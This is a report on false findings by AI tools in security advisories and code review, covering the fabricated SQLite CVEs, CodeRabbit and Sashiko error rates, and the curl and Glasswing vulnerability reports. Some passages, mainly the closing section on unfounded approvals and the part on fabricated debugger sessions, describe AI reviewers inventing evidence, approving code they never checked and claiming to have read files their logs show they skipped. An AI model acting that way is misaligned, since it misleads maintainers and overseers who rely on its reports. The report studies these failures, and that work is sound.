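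A much larger case reached the public vulnerability databases in July 2026. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a post by the security firm JFrog, Afek Berger (2026) examined advisories from a newly created GitHub repository, many of them about the database program SQLite. He compared six of the advisories with the source code of the versions they named, and also compiled SQLite and ran the sample attacks with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks triggered a memory error. Four of the six advisories show how the claims failed.

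| Advisory | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | In version 3.41.0, `exprComputeOperands()` uses memory after SQLite has freed it | The function was added in 2025, and the step that supposedly frees memory only recycles register numbers |
| CVE-2026-51303 | Version 3.51.3 fixed a fault in deleting lists | The source file did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3, and the sample attack is not valid SQL |
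| CVE-2026-51296 | `json.c` has faults at lines 3555 and 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | SQLite reads a sorting list after deleting it | The code clears the pointer immediately after the deletion |

In a wider audit of the account's 55 advisories, JFrog found that 54 were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug, but its CVE record contained unverified details. Before the audit, the US National Vulnerability Database had rated the first flaw in the table 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

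Richard Hipp (2026), who leads SQLite, reports in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE, which had assigned the identifiers, never contacted the project's developers. He also reports that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the advisories through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Alan Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its post.

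### What a person adds to a model's error

Berger's evidence that the claims are false is strong, since anyone can check them against the source code. The evidence that a language model wrote them is weaker, because it comes from GPTZero, an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. The invented functions and line numbers look like a model's work, but they don't show what the person behind the account asked for or knew.

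People have passed on false findings in different ways. Neuling named the tool he had used and withdrew his claim the next day. The person who consulted Bard said so in the report, but apparently did not check the answer. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes a submitter who answered his questions about a supposed buffer overflow with more hallucinations. Stenberg suspected that a model had written the replies too, but could not be sure.

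The HTTP/3 report may have involved deliberate deception. In *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, Harry Sintonen argues that the submitter wanted bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. In his account, the submitter responded to challenges by citing other versions of the software, with identifiers for changes that did not exist. He believes that some organisations pay for such reports because paying costs less than having an expert examine them.

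The model's part in a false bug report depends on the prompt. A model asked for an audit has fabricated evidence if it reports register values from a debugger session that never took place. But it may also invent those values because a user asked it to write a convincing report of an HTTP/3 exploit. The finished report can be identical either way, and only a log of the conversation would show what the user asked for.

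## False comments in pull-request review: measured rates

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified about 8.6 million comments that 12 AI review products posted between January 2024 and April 2026. Researchers can estimate how often AI reviewers are wrong in ordinary use by reading such comments alongside developers' replies. But developers leave most comments unanswered, and their replies are not always right.

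### Developers' replies to CodeRabbit

Lin and colleagues gathered CodeRabbit's comments from 239 open-source projects, from its release in September 2023 to September 2025. To exclude projects that had only tried it out, they required more than 20 pull requests in which someone addressed CodeRabbit by name. Developers replied to 31,073 (9%) of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit left on particular lines of code.

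The researchers sorted 297 of the answered comments by hand, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest. On the hand-sorted sample, GPT-5.1's labels matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table combines the replies with the reasons for rejection.

| Developer's response | Comments | Share of answered comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 11,297 | 36.4% |
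| Asked a colleague about it | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected: the problem does not exist | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected: the code is a deliberate compromise | 4,141 | 13.3% |
| Rejected: personal preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected: outside the purpose of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |
| Rejected: already done or already known | 822 | 2.6% |

About a quarter of the answered comments described a problem that, according to the developer, did not exist. Lin and colleagues report these as 43.3% of the rejected comments. They also call 58% of the rejected comments "invalid", but that figure includes the last two rows of the table, where the comment may well have been true.

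The labelling instructions probably inflated the rejection rate. GPT-5.1 had to record a rejection whenever a reply neither accepted the suggestion nor called on another person. A reply that only asked CodeRabbit to explain its comment would therefore count as a rejection, and GPT-5.1 would have to assign it one of the five rejection reasons.

Lin and colleagues also traced the causes of the 7,570 false positives. CodeRabbit misinterpreted the code under review in 43.4% of them, and the design or behaviour of the whole system in 43.0%. In another 10.3%, or about 780 comments, it lacked access to relevant code in other files. In the remaining 3.3%, it lacked information about how the project organised its work.

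The 10.3% probably understates how much missing context matters. A model can misunderstand a system's design because it has not read the files that explain it, and the resulting comment could easily be counted in the 43.0% group. The researchers also worked from public comments and replies, which don't show which files CodeRabbit had opened.

Developers rejected as invalid 35% of the comments about whether the code works and 25% of the comments about how easy it is to maintain. The share of CodeRabbit's comments that were accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, but the share of rejections due to false positives showed no clear trend. All of these data predate the current models.

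### Ignored comments and accepted mistakes

The 24% figure leaves out the 301,620 comments that no developer answered. The false-positive rate across all of CodeRabbit's comments could be from 2%, if all the unanswered comments were sound, to 93%, if all of them were false.

The true rate must lie somewhere in between, but the replies don't show where. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees may feel obliged to explain why. In that case, bad comments would be overrepresented among those that get replies. But a developer who has seen several bad comments may also skip later ones without reading them, whether they are right or wrong.

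The November 2026 survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* gives some evidence that developers ignore comments that deserve an answer. It had 2,590 respondents from one large software company in July and August. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 45% said that code authors didn't engage with AI comments at least half the time, and 23% said that comments they thought needed a response went unanswered at least half the time.

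Acceptance is weak evidence too. One developer interviewed for the same study described AI comments that look reasonable but make no sense, which lead people to change the code and introduce new problems. A study that counts accepted comments would score these as successes. Explicit rejections are better evidence, but a developer can reject a correct comment, as with the warning about the Slack user's ID.

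Asked directly about accuracy, 35% of survey respondents said they met inaccurate AI comments at least half the time. This figure cannot be converted into a share of comments, because someone who sees one wrong comment in every review might choose the same answer as someone who finds half of all comments wrong. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

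Respondents' explanations fit the CodeRabbit results. Thirty-two percent said the reviewer often lacked knowledge that the team had never written down, and 28% said it lacked code or documentation from outside the pull request. Seventeen percent often saw a reviewer repeat a mistake after someone had told it not to.

Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. The two results are compatible if wrong comments are easy to dismiss, though 28% often found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify. Three of the study's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the work as an intern there. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

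### Reviews of abandoned pull requests

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, Mining Software Repositories conference, 2026) compares what happened to whole pull requests that drew comments only from review bots with what happened to those that drew comments only from people. The data come from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by AI coding agents.

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
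|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Bad comments are one possible reason for the gap. Another is that people comment on changes they care about, so a pull request with no human comments may be one that nobody wanted. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

The researchers measured the quality of the comments by searching them for keywords and checking the matches by hand. A comment counted as "signal" if it concerned a serious matter, such as a crash, a failed build, a breaking change or a security hole, or an important one, such as architecture, performance or maintainability. A pull request's signal ratio was the share of all its comments that counted as signal. Of the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests closed without merging, 59 had a signal ratio of 30% or less.

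This ratio depends on what each comment is about, not whether it is true, so an invented warning of SQL injection could count as signal and a correct remark about a misspelt variable would count as noise. The ratio is also very coarse for short reviews, since a pull request with a single comment can only score 0% or 100%.

The study also can't link noise to abandonment, although its authors conclude that noise contributes to it. They calculated the ratio only for the 98 abandoned pull requests, not for the 127 that developers merged. If comments on the merged ones were equally noisy, noise wouldn't explain why the others were abandoned. Some of the noise doesn't come from language models. The most frequent reviewer on the 98 was `github-advanced-security`, a bot that posts the results of GitHub's security scanning.

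Chowdhury and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 report by Qodo, a company that sells AI code review. Qodo reported that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was enabled. The AI may have dealt with everything, or people may have stopped reviewing the code, so the figure is not evidence that the AI's comments were correct.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Linux developers send their changes to mailing lists instead of opening pull requests, but the review works in much the same way. Since March 2026, an AI reviewer called Sashiko has read every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Roman Gushchin announced it in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026), with figures from his own tests. Gushchin works at Google, which supplies the computing power and makes Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Sashiko launched with, so these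 are an AI company's figures for its own reviewer.

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier change that caused it, so one can check whether a reviewer would have caught the bug in that change. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months before. Gushchin added that some of the bugs it missed were nearly impossible to spot by reading code.

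Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the test, so the results show that Sashiko can find many bugs that the existing process lets through. Sashiko's project page suggests that this already puts it above the human level in some sense. However, the test leaves out every bug that human reviewers caught before the code went in, and Sashiko may have missed some of those.

Gushchin called false positives "much harder" to measure. A later fix proves that a bug was real, but nothing comparable proves that a comment was false, because it may describe a real bug that nobody has hit yet. Gushchin asked for a set of kernel changes vetted as correct, and the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) replied that he wasn't sure perfect ones existed.

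The Sashiko project has only an estimate of its false-positive rate, based on what it calls limited manual reviews. It puts the rate "well within 20% range", and a later version of its page adds that most of these false positives are in a grey zone. The project also warns that Sashiko may report different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice.

### The dispute over wrong comments

LWN's article *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. On 21 March he wrote that he would not apply a set of patches until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. Stoakes, who helps maintain the same code, objected strongly.

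To defend the idea, Morton searched for emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko to patch authors and counted the replies. In 22 cases the author replied that the patches needed changes, and in two that they did not. One reply was unclear, and another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. A few more authors said that their patch was fine but other code needed fixing.

The success rate among the clear yes-or-no replies is 22 out of 24, or 92%. Stoakes divided the 22 by 35, which includes the unclear reply and ten of the unanswered emails, and got 63%. The difference comes almost entirely from the unanswered emails, which Stoakes counted as failures. Leaving them out assumes that they would have turned out like the others. Some authors may also have agreed to changes just to get their patches accepted, in which case even 22 is too high.

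Stoakes objected, more convincingly, that Morton had counted reviews rather than comments. A review counts as a success if at least one of its comments is right, however many others are wrong. If each review has two comments, and each comment has an independent 50% chance of being right, 75% of reviews will contain at least one correct comment. Stoakes estimated from experience that about half of Sashiko's comments had any validity.

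The argument resumed in May, after Sashiko sent out a "Reviewed-by" tag, which reviewers use to vouch for a patch. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a tool cannot make such a statement, and put Sashiko's false positives at roughly 80–90%. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of the comments he had seen were *true* positives, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones.

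The table compares these estimates. The last column gives the number of comments a developer has to check for each valid one, which is one divided by the share of valid comments.

| Source | Share of comments that are wrong | Comments to check per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's project page | Under 20% | Under 1.25 |
| Roeck | 10–20% | 1.1–1.25 |
| Stoakes | About 50% | 2 |
| Kozlowski | 80–90% | 5–10 |

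None of the three maintainers published a count of individual comments, so these are impressions, and possibly of different things. Kozlowski described the false positives as "completely useless", and Stoakes's invalid half includes points unrelated to the patch, so both may have included remarks that were true but unhelpful. Review quality may also vary across the kernel, since Gushchin had said that some areas had good instructions for the model and others did not. According to a later message in the May discussion, the ext4 file system's developers tried sending the reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer, and were satisfied that the false-positive rate was low enough.

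Stoakes listed problems that an error rate doesn't measure. A new contributor might rewrite a patch several times to satisfy hallucinated comments, until a human reviewer has to step in. Sashiko might contradict a maintainer. A second run might raise new points about the same patch, so the author would never be finished. Some comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, which puts the work back on people already short of time.

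A correct comment can also be a burden. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) used text patterns to sort 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches. About 9% concerned bugs that predated the patch. These findings appeared in 19% of reviews and took up 28% of those reviews on average. The patch's author then has to deal with a bug the patch didn't introduce, or at least explain why not.

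A more serious worry is that false comments might make the code worse. On LWN, the reader iabervon argued that a reviewer could catch half of all bugs and still do harm if convincing false comments led developers to introduce twice as many. Paf, who uses Sashiko, thought this overblown (*False positive identification rate*, 2026). In Paf's experience, Sashiko's firm claims had all been right so far, and its weaker comments were worded as doubts. Nobody in the exchange had figures on how often developers add bugs in response to a false comment.

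Gushchin suggested to Stoakes that a reviewer that found every bug but was wrong 20% of the time would be attractive. Stoakes answered that Sashiko was very far from that. Reducing the noise could mean missing more bugs, however. Sashiko grew out of instructions written by Chris Mason, and Gushchin told Stoakes that the early versions had leaned heavily towards avoiding false positives and so missed real issues, though he had no hard data. Stoakes found Mason's instructions, run with Claude, much less noisy than Sashiko, but the different model may account for some of the improvement.

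By the end of the March exchange, Gushchin and Stoakes held fairly similar positions. Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to address everything a language model reports, but thought it reasonable to require answers to critical and high-severity findings. Stoakes wanted the maintainers of each area to decide, and to consider only serious findings that they could confirm without spending too much time.

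### How many false reports people will tolerate

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion under LWN's article, pbonzini (2026) remarked that when a maintainer raises a mistaken point, people just call it a question. He said most developers he had talked to found Sashiko's rate acceptable. pm215 replied that answering a person's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, whereas false positives from a tool are "pure loss". This is slightly too strong, because kernel developers do revise the model's instructions after false alarms, as Mason did, although the tool doesn't learn from the reply itself.

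pm215 also brought up a 2010 article by the developers of Coverity, a commercial static analyser. When mb asked for the numbers, pm215 summarised the article's advice:

- More than 30% false positives is definitely bad, and the developers aimed for less than 20%.
- If they had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, they chose fewer false alarms.
- The first few reports matter most, because users who see bad ones reject the tool.
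- An obviously stupid false positive does particular damage, since users conclude that the tool is stupid.

By this standard, CodeRabbit's 24% would fall between the target and the limit if the answered comments were typical. Sashiko would meet the target on its own project's estimate and miss it badly on Stoakes's. The thresholds are a rule of thumb from people selling the static analyser Coverity, which pm215 finds now raises far more false alarms than he would like.

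They are also more about users' patience than the value of the bugs found. A developer might gladly check ten comments to find one flaw that would corrupt people's files, but not to find one misspelt log message. Even so, Kozlowski did what the Coverity developers had warned about. He stopped reading Sashiko's reviews altogether, so he will miss the correct comments too.

The Linux kernel project has kept its AI reviewers. In July its founder, Linus Torvalds, rebuked opponents of AI in a dispute set off by Sashiko (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). In November, *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) still described maintainers as overwhelmed by unverified alerts. According to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, kernel developers have secured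 a budget for Meta's models and now run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented claims.

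## False reports in security audits: measured rates

In the published tests of 2025, most security findings by language models were false. By late 2026 the strongest models usually described a real defect, but they often called it a vulnerability when it was only a bug. Much of this change is hard to see in published rates, because some studies count such a bug as a correct finding and others count it as a false one.

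### A hundred runs on one piece of Linux

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's o3 on a vulnerability he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. When someone logs in to a session that is already active, ksmbd frees the memory that holds the user's record. On one code path it never creates a new record, and other functions can still read the freed memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of flaw, called a use-after-free, to take over a machine.

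Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, which was enough to work out the whole flaw. He told it to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. Then he ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the vulnerability in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug. Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false positives. (The numbers add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

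In these runs, o3 made 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, so 78% of its reports were false. Roughly 28% of all runs ended in a false report, and most ended with no report. The 28% is not a false-positive rate, because the code was vulnerable in every run.

Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines of code, covering every command ksmbd accepts. With this input, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, and he estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. But one of the other reports described a real vulnerability he hadn't known about. Logging off frees the same user record while a second connection to the session may still be using it. This report would have counted as false if the answer key had contained only the original flaw.

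Heelan also realised from the new report that his own proposed fix for the login flaw was incomplete. Some of o3's earlier reports had avoided his mistake, but he doubted that he would have read so many false reports carefully enough to notice. Even so, he told a reader that it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense, as long as there is some way to verify it.

### Semgrep's tests on web applications

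A few months later, the security company Semgrep ran a broader test. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) covers 11 open-source Python applications with more than 800,000 lines of code. Claude Code ran Sonnet 4, and Codex ran o4-mini. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and confirmed most of their verdicts on running software. The table shows how many of the reported vulnerabilities were real.

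| Vulnerability class | What an attacker can do | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Get in without a valid login | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | Open someone else's record by changing an ID in a request | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
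| SQL injection | Insert database commands | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests of the attacker's choice | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Total | | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

The totals of 14% and 18% are precision figures, although Semgrep calls them "true positive rates" and calls the remaining 86% and 82% "false positive rates". Semgrep could not measure recall because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the applications contain.

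SQL injection and cross-site scripting were especially hard for both tools. To confirm either, a reviewer has to trace user input through several functions and files and check that nothing sanitizes it along the way. Semgrep found that the models often lost track of the data or overlooked the code that sanitized it. An IDOR can be simpler to spot, because the permission check may be missing from the function that handles the request. But the results varied greatly between applications. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR findings in one application were real, and all seven in another were false.

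The prompt may have made the results worse. Semgrep's researchers told the tool that several vulnerabilities of the class in question had already been reported, and they asked for all of them. They used this wording for every class in every application, whether or not there was anything to find. When they instead ran Anthropic's ready-made security review command on three of the applications, it found a single cross-site scripting flaw and missed many of the issues that the leading prompt had turned up.

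Some of the false positives were still reasonable advice. For example, Claude Code often suggested a safer way to write a database query that was already safe. Other suggestions would have caused damage, such as fixes that escaped text twice and broke the page.

Repeating the same request also gave different findings. In one application, three identical IDOR searches produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Scanning code repeatedly may therefore catch flaws that a single scan would miss, but it will also produce more false findings to check.

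Semgrep has since tested newer models on IDORs. *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026) reuses applications from Semgrep's earlier research and ranks the models by F1, with GLM 5.2 ahead of Claude. In another comparison, with 275 hand-checked labels, Semgrep reports that its own product found 59.9% of the real flaws, Anthropic's Claude Security with the Mythos model found 13.9%, and OpenAI's Codex Security found 11.3%. Semgrep was comparing its product with its rivals', and these figures measure recall, so they don't show whether the 86% has fallen.

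### curl: from invented reports to plain bugs

The curl project has received AI-written reports for longer than most projects, and it publishes its assessments of them. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. Many of the bad reports were fabricated, such as one that described an HTTP/3 exploit and included a made-up debugger session. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

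The reports soon returned, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that what he calls "high quality chaos" began around March. Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the reward for junk reports. However, Catanzaro (2026) describes the same improvement in reports to GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, so better models probably account for much of it. The best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

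The clearest figures on the new kind of error have since come from OSS Scanner, a service that sends the model's findings to participating projects without human review. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, most of them rated low in severity. Stenberg reports what the maintainers decided in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
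| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

If only vulnerabilities count as correct, 89% of the 45 findings were false positives, but at most four (9%) were hallucinated. The one completely wrong finding described curl's safe code as dangerous and proposed a replacement that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

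Other vulnerability reports to curl also often describe plain bugs, though less often than the scanner's did. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports were plain bugs, and the average share of confirmed vulnerabilities was higher than the scanner's 11%. Part of the gap exists because curl has raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some findings that the maintainers now class as bugs might have received a CVE a year earlier.

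A model can understand the code perfectly and still go wrong by reporting a real bug that leaves hardly anyone open to attack. curl's library has hundreds of options, and a model can search for a combination that makes it misbehave. Stenberg complains that many of these combinations would never occur in a real application. Others fail every time, so a programmer who tried one would notice immediately.

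The maintainers can also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from a bug. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then deciding it was just a bug.

Two smaller batches had similar results. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false positives and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote soon afterwards that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

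Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a report of a high-severity flaw, the project's first since 2023, led curl to bring its October release forward by a few weeks. By November he had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year. He also wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring.

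Other projects still receive fabricated findings. Catanzaro says most reports to GNOME are now pretty good, but fake stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to a crash) are "sadly also not uncommon". The fabricated SQLite advisories also date from this summer.

### Glasswing and its 94%

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in widely used software before attackers do. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source findings on a public dashboard. These are the totals for 2 November.

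| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Reported without outside review (part of the 5,087) | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

The six firms confirmed 94.2% of the issues they reviewed, far above any rate in the 2025 studies. They reproduced each issue, judged whether it was a real bug and rated its severity. Anthropic had engaged all six, but reproducing a bug is a fairly objective test.

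The 94.2% covers only 17% of the candidates, and these were not a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings rated critical or high, so the rate among the rest may be higher or lower. Most of the reports that maintainers received had skipped the outside review, and the share was higher earlier. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a total of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities on 22 May. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them (about 71%) unvetted, according to *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

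The rate also depends on a generous definition of a true positive. It includes duplicates of known bugs and "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but lies outside what the project tries to defend against, or in code that attackers can't normally reach. curl's maintainers would file many of these under "just a bug". Scored in roughly the same way, the 45 findings from OSS Scanner would have a true positive rate of 41 out of 45, or 91%. The 94% and curl's 11% look contradictory but mostly answer different questions. (curl is only one project, of course, and one that people have audited unusually thoroughly.)

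Claude also tends to overrate severity. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings of findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

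### VulnCheck's objections

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and has followed Glasswing since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down its 7,349 entries as follows:

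- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed
- 217 marked fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

Garrity asks how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November when so many entries were duplicates or withdrawn. The definitions mostly explain this. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger marks an entry as a duplicate if it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. An entry can count as withdrawn because Anthropic retracted the claim, the issue was already known, or someone edited the entry's details. Neither number is a count of false findings. Garrity reads the duplicates as a sign that other people found the bugs first, which doesn't fit Anthropic's definition.

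Anthropic says it had reported many of the duplicates to maintainers, and in November it lowered three of its totals as a result. Some maintainers must have received more than one report of the same bug. The 6,009 confirmed findings may also represent fewer than 6,009 separate bugs.

The 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn include thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked, so Poireault is too generous to Anthropic in describing them as validated vulnerabilities.

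Garrity's comparison of 37,966 findings with 217 fixes is too harsh. The dashboard counts 629 patched findings, only 217 of which have the status "fixed" in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Those 629 are still only 12% of the findings reported, but an unfixed finding is not necessarily false. Maintainers may not have read it yet, or may have confirmed it and put it behind something more urgent. More than half of the reported entries were added to the ledger after VulnCheck's count in early September, so many were probably still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before publication. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

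A fix also doesn't prove that a reported problem was a vulnerability, because maintainers fix ordinary bugs too. Of the 41 real problems that OSS Scanner found in curl, only five were vulnerabilities, but 30 had been dealt with when Stenberg published his results.

### Firefox

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser has produced some of the largest numbers of fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

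The people who judged these findings own the code and had to repair it, so they had little reason to accept false ones. This makes the 271 fixes stronger evidence of real defects than a hired reviewer's verdict would be. But nobody can calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how many findings Mozilla rejected. With the same 271 fixes, the rate would be about 10% if Mozilla rejected 30 findings and 50% if it rejected 271.

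Cloudflare, another Glasswing partner, has found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic, which reports this opinion, gives no figure for either rate.

### The cost of triage

A report of a real bug takes much longer to assess than a report of an invented one, because someone has to understand the bug and then work out whether an attacker could exploit it. In his October talk, Stenberg said that assessment takes hours to days per report, and longer for higher-quality reports. Once the project has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick.

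If each of curl's 45 findings took four hours to triage, the total would be 180 hours, or 36 hours for each of the five vulnerabilities. If the maintainers also value the 36 plain bugs, the time falls to about four and a half hours per useful finding. Stenberg is glad to have bugs reported, but notes that these bugs were mostly theoretical problems that no user had run into.

His slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Contrast Security puts the cost of that review at $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the cost would be far higher if each finding took as long to review as a report to curl does.

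Many people now run similar models on the same code, which produces duplicate reports. These add to the reviewing work, because someone has to read each one closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate. Garrity found 18 published Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

In July 2026 curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg says the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. He knew of no major incident caused by the pause, but said it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report suspected flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Attackers can also read these reports, a risk curl accepts only for the less serious flaws.

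Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that reading the security inbox is now about as productive as reading a model's raw output. Valsorda used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, and taught new members that they owed every vulnerability report a prompt answer, because the reporter was offering a rare insight and keeping it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can both get similar findings from a model, so the insight and the secrecy are both less valuable. The bottleneck is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't do that for the maintainers because they have no reason to trust the stranger's verdict.

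This probably undervalues a good report. Stenberg says that AI-assisted reports now often include a working proof of concept, which maintainers can run without having to trust the sender. A working proof shows that the bug exists, but maintainers must still decide whether it matters. Stenberg also rejects ignoring AI reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities that would leave users exposed. Catanzaro wants GNOME projects to drop their bans on AI-written reports, since nearly all vulnerability reports now come from AI.

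Maintainers who sign up for OSS Scanner sort its findings themselves. Anthropic introduced it because its own reviewers could not keep up. By October they had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. curl joined willingly, but Stenberg writes that the project may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

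## Incomplete checks and unfounded approvals

A reviewer that reports no problems may not have looked for them. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most changes, but concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model "may silently produce an approval".

Several failures can lie behind a clean report:

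- The reviewer never opened some of the files.
- It stopped searching after it found one bug.
- It noticed the problem but let the code through.
- It claimed to have read everything, and its log shows otherwise.

### Files the reviewer never opened

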